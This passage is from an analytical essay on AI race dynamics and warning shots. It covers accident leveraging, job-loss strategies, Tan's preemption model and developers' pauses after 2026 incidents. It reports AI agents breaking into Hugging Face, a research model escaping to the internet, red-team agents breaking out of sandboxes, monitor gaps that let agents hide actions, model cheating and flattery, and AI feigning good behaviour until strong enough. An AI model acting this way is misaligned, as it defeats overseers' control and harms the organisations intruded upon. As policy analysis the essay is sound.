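The first three steps don't guarantee that the replacement will be better. Shaviro, who is sympathetic to accelerationism, admits that when people push contradictions until they explode, they "cannot be sure what the outcome will be". Srnicek and Williams call it naive to expect a good new system to emerge spontaneously after a revolution. Sharzer similarly draws on the revolutionary Leon Trotsky, who thought that workers' power depended on their organisation and willingness to fight, not simply on how advanced technology was.

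Marx's own speech contains an example of progress without a collapse. English workers sided with the manufacturers to defeat the landlords over the Corn Laws. The landlords took revenge by helping the workers pass a law limiting the working day to ten hours, which the workers had wanted for thirty years. The workers won it because their opponents were divided and they already knew what to ask for.

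If an AI model became too notorious to sell, its most likely replacement would be a competitor's model or the same developer's next one, and the same pressures would shape both. Something better could replace it only if someone had a workable alternative ready, such as a tested safety rule and an agency able to enforce it. Pressure on AI companies doesn't create these things, and it may leave people less time to prepare them.

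### Finding flaws while systems are weak

A supporter of more pressure can make a more modest argument that doesn't rely on the hope of revolution. Every AI system has flaws, and pressure exposes some of them sooner. It is better to find them while the systems are still too weak to do great harm. If developers moved cautiously and the flaws stayed hidden, people might first discover them in a much more powerful system.

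This argument is serious, and some evidence supports it. OpenAI quickly withdrew an update that made GPT-4o flatter users, and few people would have taken the problem so seriously if it had appeared only in a laboratory. GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating was also obvious enough for METR to study.

But early discovery only helps under certain conditions:

- **People can undo the harm.** A company can withdraw a flattering chatbot, but it can't take back a model that thousands of people have downloaded.
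- **The weak system fails in the same way as the strong one would.** A model that cheats clumsily may tell researchers little about one that can hide its cheating.
- **Someone notices and can act in time.** OpenAI had warnings weeks before the Hugging Face break-in but didn't stop its agents in time.
- **The developer fixes the cause.** If it only trains the model to pass the test it failed, the early warning can make later failures harder to find. Developers can reduce this risk by keeping some tests separate and never training on them.

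The argument also confuses pressure on a model with pressure on the company that builds it. Even without competitors, a developer can put pressure on its model and reveal flaws by giving it difficult tasks, hiring people to attack it and letting outsiders test it. Competition puts pressure on the company, often leaving it less time to study the test results.

Competition can still help expose flaws if rivals look for faults in each other's systems and publish them. They have a commercial reason to do this, and a company finds it harder to ignore a fault that a competitor has made public. But rivals will mostly look for faults that would embarrass the other company and not themselves. If all their models share a weakness because the companies trained them in much the same way, no company gains much by pointing it out.

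## Would a serious failure make developers and governments change course?

A failure that alarms people while AI systems are still fairly weak could do some good, even if it doesn't bring down the AI industry, because developers might slow down or governments might make them. Some philosophers have built strategies on this hope, but in one economist's model it usually fails. The incidents of 2026 offer a first, rough test of whether failures have this effect.

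### The doomed climber

*AI Safety*, by Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne, describes a rock climber who is bound to fall. She is four feet up and asks you for chalk to improve her grip. You should refuse, because the chalk would only let her climb higher before she falls, and she might then die instead of breaking a few bones.

They argue that safety work on AI could be like the chalk. Their argument has four premises:

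1. AI will cause a serious failure at some point, which they define as an event directly responsible for at least 10,000 deaths.
2. The more powerful we expect AI to be when it first fails, the worse we should expect the world to be.
3. With safety work, we should expect AI to be more powerful when it first fails.
4. We shouldn't do something if we expect it to make things worse.

If all four are true, we shouldn't do safety work. Cappelen and colleagues present this conclusion partly as a puzzle, but find it hard to avoid. They don't apply the argument to precautions such as sterilising surgical instruments, because clean instruments don't grow more dangerous over time.

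An optimist could say that safety measures will improve faster than the dangers grow. Cappelen and colleagues reply that every safeguard depends on fallible people and devices. Near-perfect safety also requires precision, whereas a powerful system can do enormous damage by acting at random. Even if safety measures usually stay ahead of the dangers, a single lapse could be disastrous.

The second premise seems more doubtful, because it ranks outcomes by the first failure alone, and people care about all of them. Suppose that without a safety measure, AI would cause disasters in years 2, 4, 6 and 8, each worse than the last. With the measure, only the disasters in years 4 and 8 would happen. The first disaster would then be a worse one, but the measure would prevent two disasters and add none, so it is plainly worth having.

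The argument is much stronger if the first disaster stops AI development, because an early disaster would then prevent all the later ones. But Cappelen and colleagues call it "somewhat naive" to expect a severe first failure to end all AI development. If they are right, a mild failure is even less likely to end it.

They also have the more practical worry that AI that seems safe will attract more money and so become dangerous sooner. Sterri and Skjelbred's *Automation and Its Discontents* gives a plausible example. Training models on human ratings began partly as safety research, and it arguably made chatbots reliable enough to sell. This is a reason to prefer safety work that doesn't speed up development, but hardly a reason to abandon safety work.

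### Using accidents to win a ban

In *AI Survival Stories*, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne describe four main ways humanity could survive extremely powerful AI or avoid building it. Technical barriers could stop progress, people could ban the research, the AI could have no goals that would lead it to destroy us, or people could reliably detect and disable any AI with such goals. They see serious difficulties with all four.

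A ban requires decision-makers who believe AI is extremely dangerous, think the danger outweighs the benefits, and can act together. An accident could persuade them of the danger. It could also make agreement easier by giving them something obvious to ban, such as the capability that caused the accident.

Preventing accidents might therefore make a later, larger disaster more likely. Cappelen and colleagues imagine that in 2030 a safety technology stops an AI system from destroying a small city. Nobody feels much alarm, so development continues. In 2040 a stronger system gets past the same technology and destroys humanity.

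Under a proposal called accident leveraging, people working on safety would put more effort into turning an accident or near-accident into a ban on dangerous research.

Their method of estimating risk helps show how large the hidden harm would have to be. It multiplies the chances that each route to survival fails, given that the earlier ones have failed. One of their hypothetical characters gives technical barriers a 10 percent chance of saving us, a ban 20 percent, safe goals 50 percent and oversight 40 percent. The chance of destruction is then 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.6, or 21.6 percent.

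Suppose that safety work prevents accidents and so halves the chance of a ban, from 20 to 10 percent. If it also raises the chance that oversight succeeds from 40 to 50 percent, the risk of destruction still falls, to about 20 percent. If it raises that chance only to 45 percent, the risk rises to about 22 percent. Safety work can therefore increase the risk of destruction, but only if it greatly reduces the chance of a ban while doing little for oversight. Nobody has measured either effect, and the calculation leaves out the people saved from the accidents themselves.

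### Is it wrong to let accidents happen?

Sterri and Skjelbred object that it is probably wrong to make serious accidents more likely to get a ban that may never come and may not be necessary.

In a reply to their critics, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne say they don't support causing accidents. They also don't support allowing them in the morally important sense, meaning that someone ought to help and knows they could have prevented the accident. They only want people to work harder for a ban after an accident.

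This answers the objection as it applies to campaigning, but it is less convincing for another part of the original proposal. Cappelen and colleagues suggest that supporters of accident leveraging may have reason to prefer rules that hold developers liable after an accident to rules that require a licence before release. They say that liability rules are less likely to prevent accidents. Someone who opposes licensing for that reason is accepting extra accidents for the sake of a ban, even without causing any particular one.

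### Would an accident have the right effect?

Someone with no moral objection to the strategy might still doubt that it would work, because a company can describe an accident as a fault that it has now fixed. Cappelen and colleagues expect companies to do this. They say the strategy would need an accident that an AI system clearly caused and that would be hard to prevent by adjusting that system. They also want campaigners to blame the whole industry rather than a few bad companies.

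*Will there be warning shots?* (2025), from If Anyone Builds It, the online companion to a book arguing for a halt to frontier AI, describes how an accident could even help developers. If a terrorist tricked an AI system into helping to make a biological weapon, developers could say that the system was too stupid to notice the trick and that the answer is smarter AI.

Some faults are fixable, however, and banning a technology because of one would be wrong. The same page contrasts AI with the Apollo 1 fire, which killed three astronauts in 1967. NASA understood its spacecraft well enough to trace the probable causes and change the design, and six of the seven later missions sent to land on the Moon succeeded. AI developers often can't explain a failure in the same detail, so they retrain the model until the bad behaviour becomes rare. An AI company's claim to have fixed a fault is therefore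 much less reassuring than the same claim from NASA.

The accident also has to be the right size. Small accidents are likely but don't alarm people enough, while an enormous one could leave nobody able to respond. Cappelen and colleagues accept this and say the strategy's chances depend on how likely each size of accident is and how likely each is to lead to a ban. They add that a near-accident might be enough.

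The historical examples are mixed. Cappelen and colleagues point out that the Hindenburg disaster ended the development of airships and that nuclear accidents made reactors harder to build. But cars kill more than a million people a year and polluted air about seven million, and neither has led to a ban. People may tolerate a large number of deaths every year more easily than a single spectacular disaster. If Anyone Builds It adds the case of COVID. Whether or not the virus came from a laboratory, the possibility that it did seemed an excellent reason to stop research that makes viruses more dangerous, yet as of August 2025 that research continued largely unrestricted.

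Sterri and Skjelbred think the biggest problem with accident leveraging is that the most dangerous systems may give no warning. An AI system aiming to take control would have good reason to behave well until it was strong enough to succeed. Accidents would then come only from weaker or clumsier systems, and people might draw the wrong lesson from those accidents.

The break-in at Hugging Face shows that at least some dangerous behaviour appears early, and the agents wrote down what they were planning. A more capable system might not be as open about its plans, so the lack of a new accident would be poor evidence of safety.

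### Using anger about jobs instead

Sterri and Skjelbred agree that people probably won't support a ban until AI has hurt them, but they would rather rely on lost jobs than on accidents. Their argument runs as follows:

- AI will probably replace many workers, and if it does so quickly, many will be unemployed or fear that they soon will be.
- Companies can't easily dismiss mass unemployment as a technical fault.
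- Unions and worried business owners can reach far more people than AI safety groups can, and labour movements can cooperate across borders.
- Campaigners can turn this anger into a demand for an international ban on frontier research.

The speed of job losses matters because gradual losses give governments time to offer small concessions and people time to find other work. Workers may also blame themselves for failing to learn new skills, instead of seeing a shared problem.

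Sterri and Skjelbred therefore say it might make sense, for a time, to support accelerationist policies and oppose measures that reduce the harm to workers, such as labour protections, taxes on AI use or a universal basic income. Workers, they write, "need to feel the pain to rise to the occasion". This is close to Marx's reason for voting for free trade, though the aim is to stop a technology rather than replace capitalism.

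They consider the strategy ethically dubious, but less so than accident leveraging. People generally accept that a firm may replace workers with machines, partly because automation has made almost everyone richer in the long run. That defence seems weaker for campaigners who also oppose help for the workers, because their strategy depends on the workers suffering, which automation usually doesn't.

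Mass unemployment could also make other dangers worse. Sterri and Skjelbred mention skilled people who turn to violence, authoritarian governments that refuse to cooperate, and a higher risk of war. They argue that slowing automation would probably not be feasible, and could be dangerous if it were. Companies would keep developing stronger models in private and release them all at once when the restrictions ended.

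Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne know of no good example of a permanent ban that resulted from labour unrest. The Luddites, who attacked textile machinery in nineteenth-century England, failed to stop its spread. The closest to a success is a New Jersey law that still forbids drivers to pump their own petrol. Cappelen and colleagues also doubt that unrest would spread across borders, because angry American workers have little influence on Chinese policy. Countries without a ban would grow faster, which would tempt others to drop theirs.

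Faster automation could even make a ban harder, because removing AI becomes expensive once hospitals, banks and factories depend on it. Cappelen and colleagues don't know whether this would outweigh the extra public support for a ban.

Another difficulty is that AI could become dangerous before it has replaced many workers. Sterri and Skjelbred think this is unlikely, because investors will pay for stronger models only if earlier ones sell. That may be true of the industry as a whole, but dangerous abilities can appear in a laboratory well before any product that replaces workers. The model behind most of the Hugging Face attack, for example, was a research model that OpenAI didn't plan to release.

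The strategy also needs some campaigners to speed up automation while others organise against it. Sterri and Skjelbred admit that it could be self-defeating if the public found out about it, and publishing it in a journal makes that more likely.

### Why a bigger disaster may not deter anyone

All these strategies assume that people who see the danger more clearly will act differently. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, the economist David Tan describes a race in which seeing the danger more clearly wouldn't change what people do. In the model's simplest version, two developers can each pay to launch an AGI. If a launch succeeds, the winner gets the whole prize, but if it fails, it causes a disaster that harms both developers equally, whoever launched.

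Suppose a launch costs 10 and has an 80 percent chance of success. If it succeeds, the developer that launched wins a prize of 30. If it fails, each developer loses 100. A developer that launches expects 24 from the prize, minus 20 for the risk of failure and 10 for the launch, a total of −6. If it waits, its rival launches instead. The developer then gets no prize but still faces the same risk, so it expects −20, a larger loss than if it had launched.

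If the disaster were ten times as harmful, launching would be worth −186 and waiting −200. The difference would still be 14, because the extra harm lowers both values equally. The size of the disaster therefore does not affect the choice between launching and waiting, which Tan calls the cancellation effect.

The table gives the smallest prize that would justify a launch by three standards, using Tan's formulas and the same invented numbers.

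| Cost of disaster to each developer | Better than letting the rival launch | Better for the developer than no launch by anyone | Better for both developers together than no launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 12.5 | 37.5 | 62.5 |
| 1,000 | 12.5 | 262.5 | 512.5 |

A racing developer acts according to the second column. The gap between that column and the others grows with the size of the disaster, so people who learn that the danger is greater than they thought will find the race more foolish, but they won't have a stronger reason to leave it.

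The result does not extend to news about the probability of disaster. If a failure convinces developers that a launch is less likely to succeed, the prize is worth less to them. But the effect may be small, since in this example a developer with a prize of 100 would launch unless the chance of success fell below 10 percent.

A warning shot can even speed up the race. Suppose a developer thinks its own AGI has an 80 percent chance of success and its rival's only 70 percent. By its own estimate, launching first lowers the risk of disaster from 30 to 20 percent. If it values avoiding a disaster at 100, that reduction is worth 10, enough to justify launching even if there were no prize. The worse it expects a disaster to be, the stronger its reason to be first. Tan cites Amodei, Altman and Musk as having justified racing by saying they would be more careful than their rivals, though they can't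 all be right. The same formula gives a developer that trusts its rival more than itself a reason to wait, but executives seldom make that argument.

### What the cancellation depends on

The result depends mainly on the assumption that if one developer waits, the other immediately launches an equally dangerous system. If waiting meant that nobody launched, a developer would be choosing between launching and staying safe, and how bad a disaster would be would again affect its decision. Tan makes this point about nuclear weapons. A country that doesn't strike first can usually expect to survive, so it has more reason to hold back when war would be more destructive.

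A warning shot could therefore work by changing what developers expect of each other. Tan discusses a model by the research organisation RAND in which mutual restraint is stable when the danger exceeds the advantage of being first. That model covers a choice made before a race begins, but the developers Tan describes are already racing and expect their rival to continue. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms that have already started racing do stop if the risk is high enough. In practice, the outcome depends heavily on whether a developer can see that its rival has stopped.

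Tan also assumes that the disaster hurts both developers equally. That is true of human extinction but not of a break-in at another company, after which the developer responsible faces embarrassment, angry customers and perhaps lawsuits. A small accident could deter a developer more than the thought of a catastrophe does, because less of the harm falls on its rival.

Tan concludes that a warning shot will matter if it leads governments to change what developers stand to lose or win. For example, governments could require a deposit that a developer forfeits if it launches without an independent safety certificate. For a racing developer to match the last column of the table, the deposit would have to be twice what each developer would lose in a disaster. No company could afford that for a global catastrophe, but Tan argues that smaller deposits would still help. In the example, a deposit of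 50 would raise the smallest prize worth racing for from 12.5 to 25.

The other possibility is to share the prize. If the loser received 40 percent, a developer in the example would again wait until a launch was good for both. With an equal split, neither would gain anything by being first.

Inspections alone could have mixed results. A leader that sees its rival is years away can take the time to be careful, but a developer that learns its rival is about to launch may rush out an unsafe system. Tan therefore recommends combining inspections with a shared prize.

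### What executives said after July 2026

The months after the break-in at Hugging Face are a test of whether a modest warning shot can make developers and governments change course. The agents broke into real companies' systems, so the danger was no longer hypothetical, but the incidents were far smaller than the disasters Cappelen and colleagues have in mind.

Publicly stated opinions changed quickly. On 12 September, Amodei called for the industry to slow down when its safeguards can't keep up. According to Business Standard, in 2023 he had seen little sense in a slowdown, because models were too weak to act coherently on their own or carry out serious cyberattacks. Now he thought an extra year or two before AI reached "critical levels" could greatly reduce the risk. He proposed independent evaluators inside each company, common standards for American developers, and international agreements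 that might include a speed limit on AI that improves itself.

Amodei's rivals were unusually supportive of his essay. Altman agreed with it and said OpenAI would also give outside evaluators the kind of access employees have. Musk wrote "Dario is right" and repeated his suggestion that developers examine one another's models before release. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind called the essay the "right path forward". In July, Hassabis had proposed that an industry-wide body test frontier models and coordinate a slowdown if the risks became severe.

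The incidents were probably not Amodei's only reason for asking for a slowdown. He also said that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors, so he might have asked even without a break-in. Such a request is also weak evidence that a developer will slow down. A chief executive who would like everyone to slow down loses nothing by saying so, and Tan's developers would say the same while preparing to launch.

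### What the pauses achieved

Some companies took action. In August, OpenAI said it had temporarily slowed the scaling of its models. Business Standard reports that it did so because of the Hugging Face incident and early evidence that its upcoming model, Astra, might reach the level of hacking ability that OpenAI calls "critical". The company also delayed parts of Astra's development and release while it strengthened the safeguards.

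In September, an OpenAI research model used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet. The company stopped training its most capable models, then had teams of AI agents try to break out of its systems. The agents succeeded in several ways, moving between machines and reaching the internet through previously unknown flaws. OpenAI fixed the flaws they found and resumed training on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

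The pause was short but useful, because OpenAI found and repaired real weaknesses. It also fit the pattern that critics of warning shots expect, in which a developer fixes the faults behind an incident and then carries on. OpenAI said its tests had found no easy way for agents to reach the internet while hiding from its monitors.

The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that two outside reviewers, METR and Redwood Research, had found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems during a pilot review earlier in the year. Agents could have used one of them to hide hundreds of their actions from the monitors. OpenAI said it had since patched all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but neither reviewer had checked the fixes.

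Anthropic's training delay of at least six weeks was longer, but both pauses are short compared with the year or two that Amodei thought would help. Each company also decided for itself when to pause and resume.

Still, the pauses are evidence against the bleakest reading of Tan's model, in which developers never wait. A real developer can stop for a few weeks without giving up the whole prize. The incidents also didn't harm all developers equally. The Straits Times reports that OpenAI has had to tell more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, an expense and embarrassment that its competitors don't bear.

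### Why no speed limit followed

Governments did less to change the pace. Neither the White House Accord nor California's older law, SB 53, limits the speed of AI development. At the end of November, the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI were still asking for common limits, which suggests that the United States had not yet imposed them.

Business Standard gives much the same explanation as the race models. A company that slows down alone could lose ground to its rivals, and the US government wants to stay ahead of China. The incidents changed neither fact. None of the responses made developers share the prize, and the Accord didn't penalize unsafe launches, so Tan's model would also predict short pauses at most.

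A supporter of accident leveraging could reasonably reply that the incidents were too small, since nobody had died in the break-ins, or that five months is too soon to judge, since international agreements usually take years. But supporters should then say in advance what size of accident and how much time would be a fair test. Otherwise, they can explain away every warning shot that leads to no change by saying that the next one will be bigger.

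Having a plan ready may matter more than the size of the failure. *If Anyone Builds It* notes that after the attacks of 11 September 2001, the United States overthrew the largely unrelated government of Iraq, because some officials already wanted to and the attacks gave them an excuse. The example shows that governments in a crisis may adopt a plan that somebody has already made. Hassabis's testing body could be such a plan for AI. To slow a race, it would also need the power to stop a developer that refused to cooperate, and someone would have to decide before the next accident how it would use that power.
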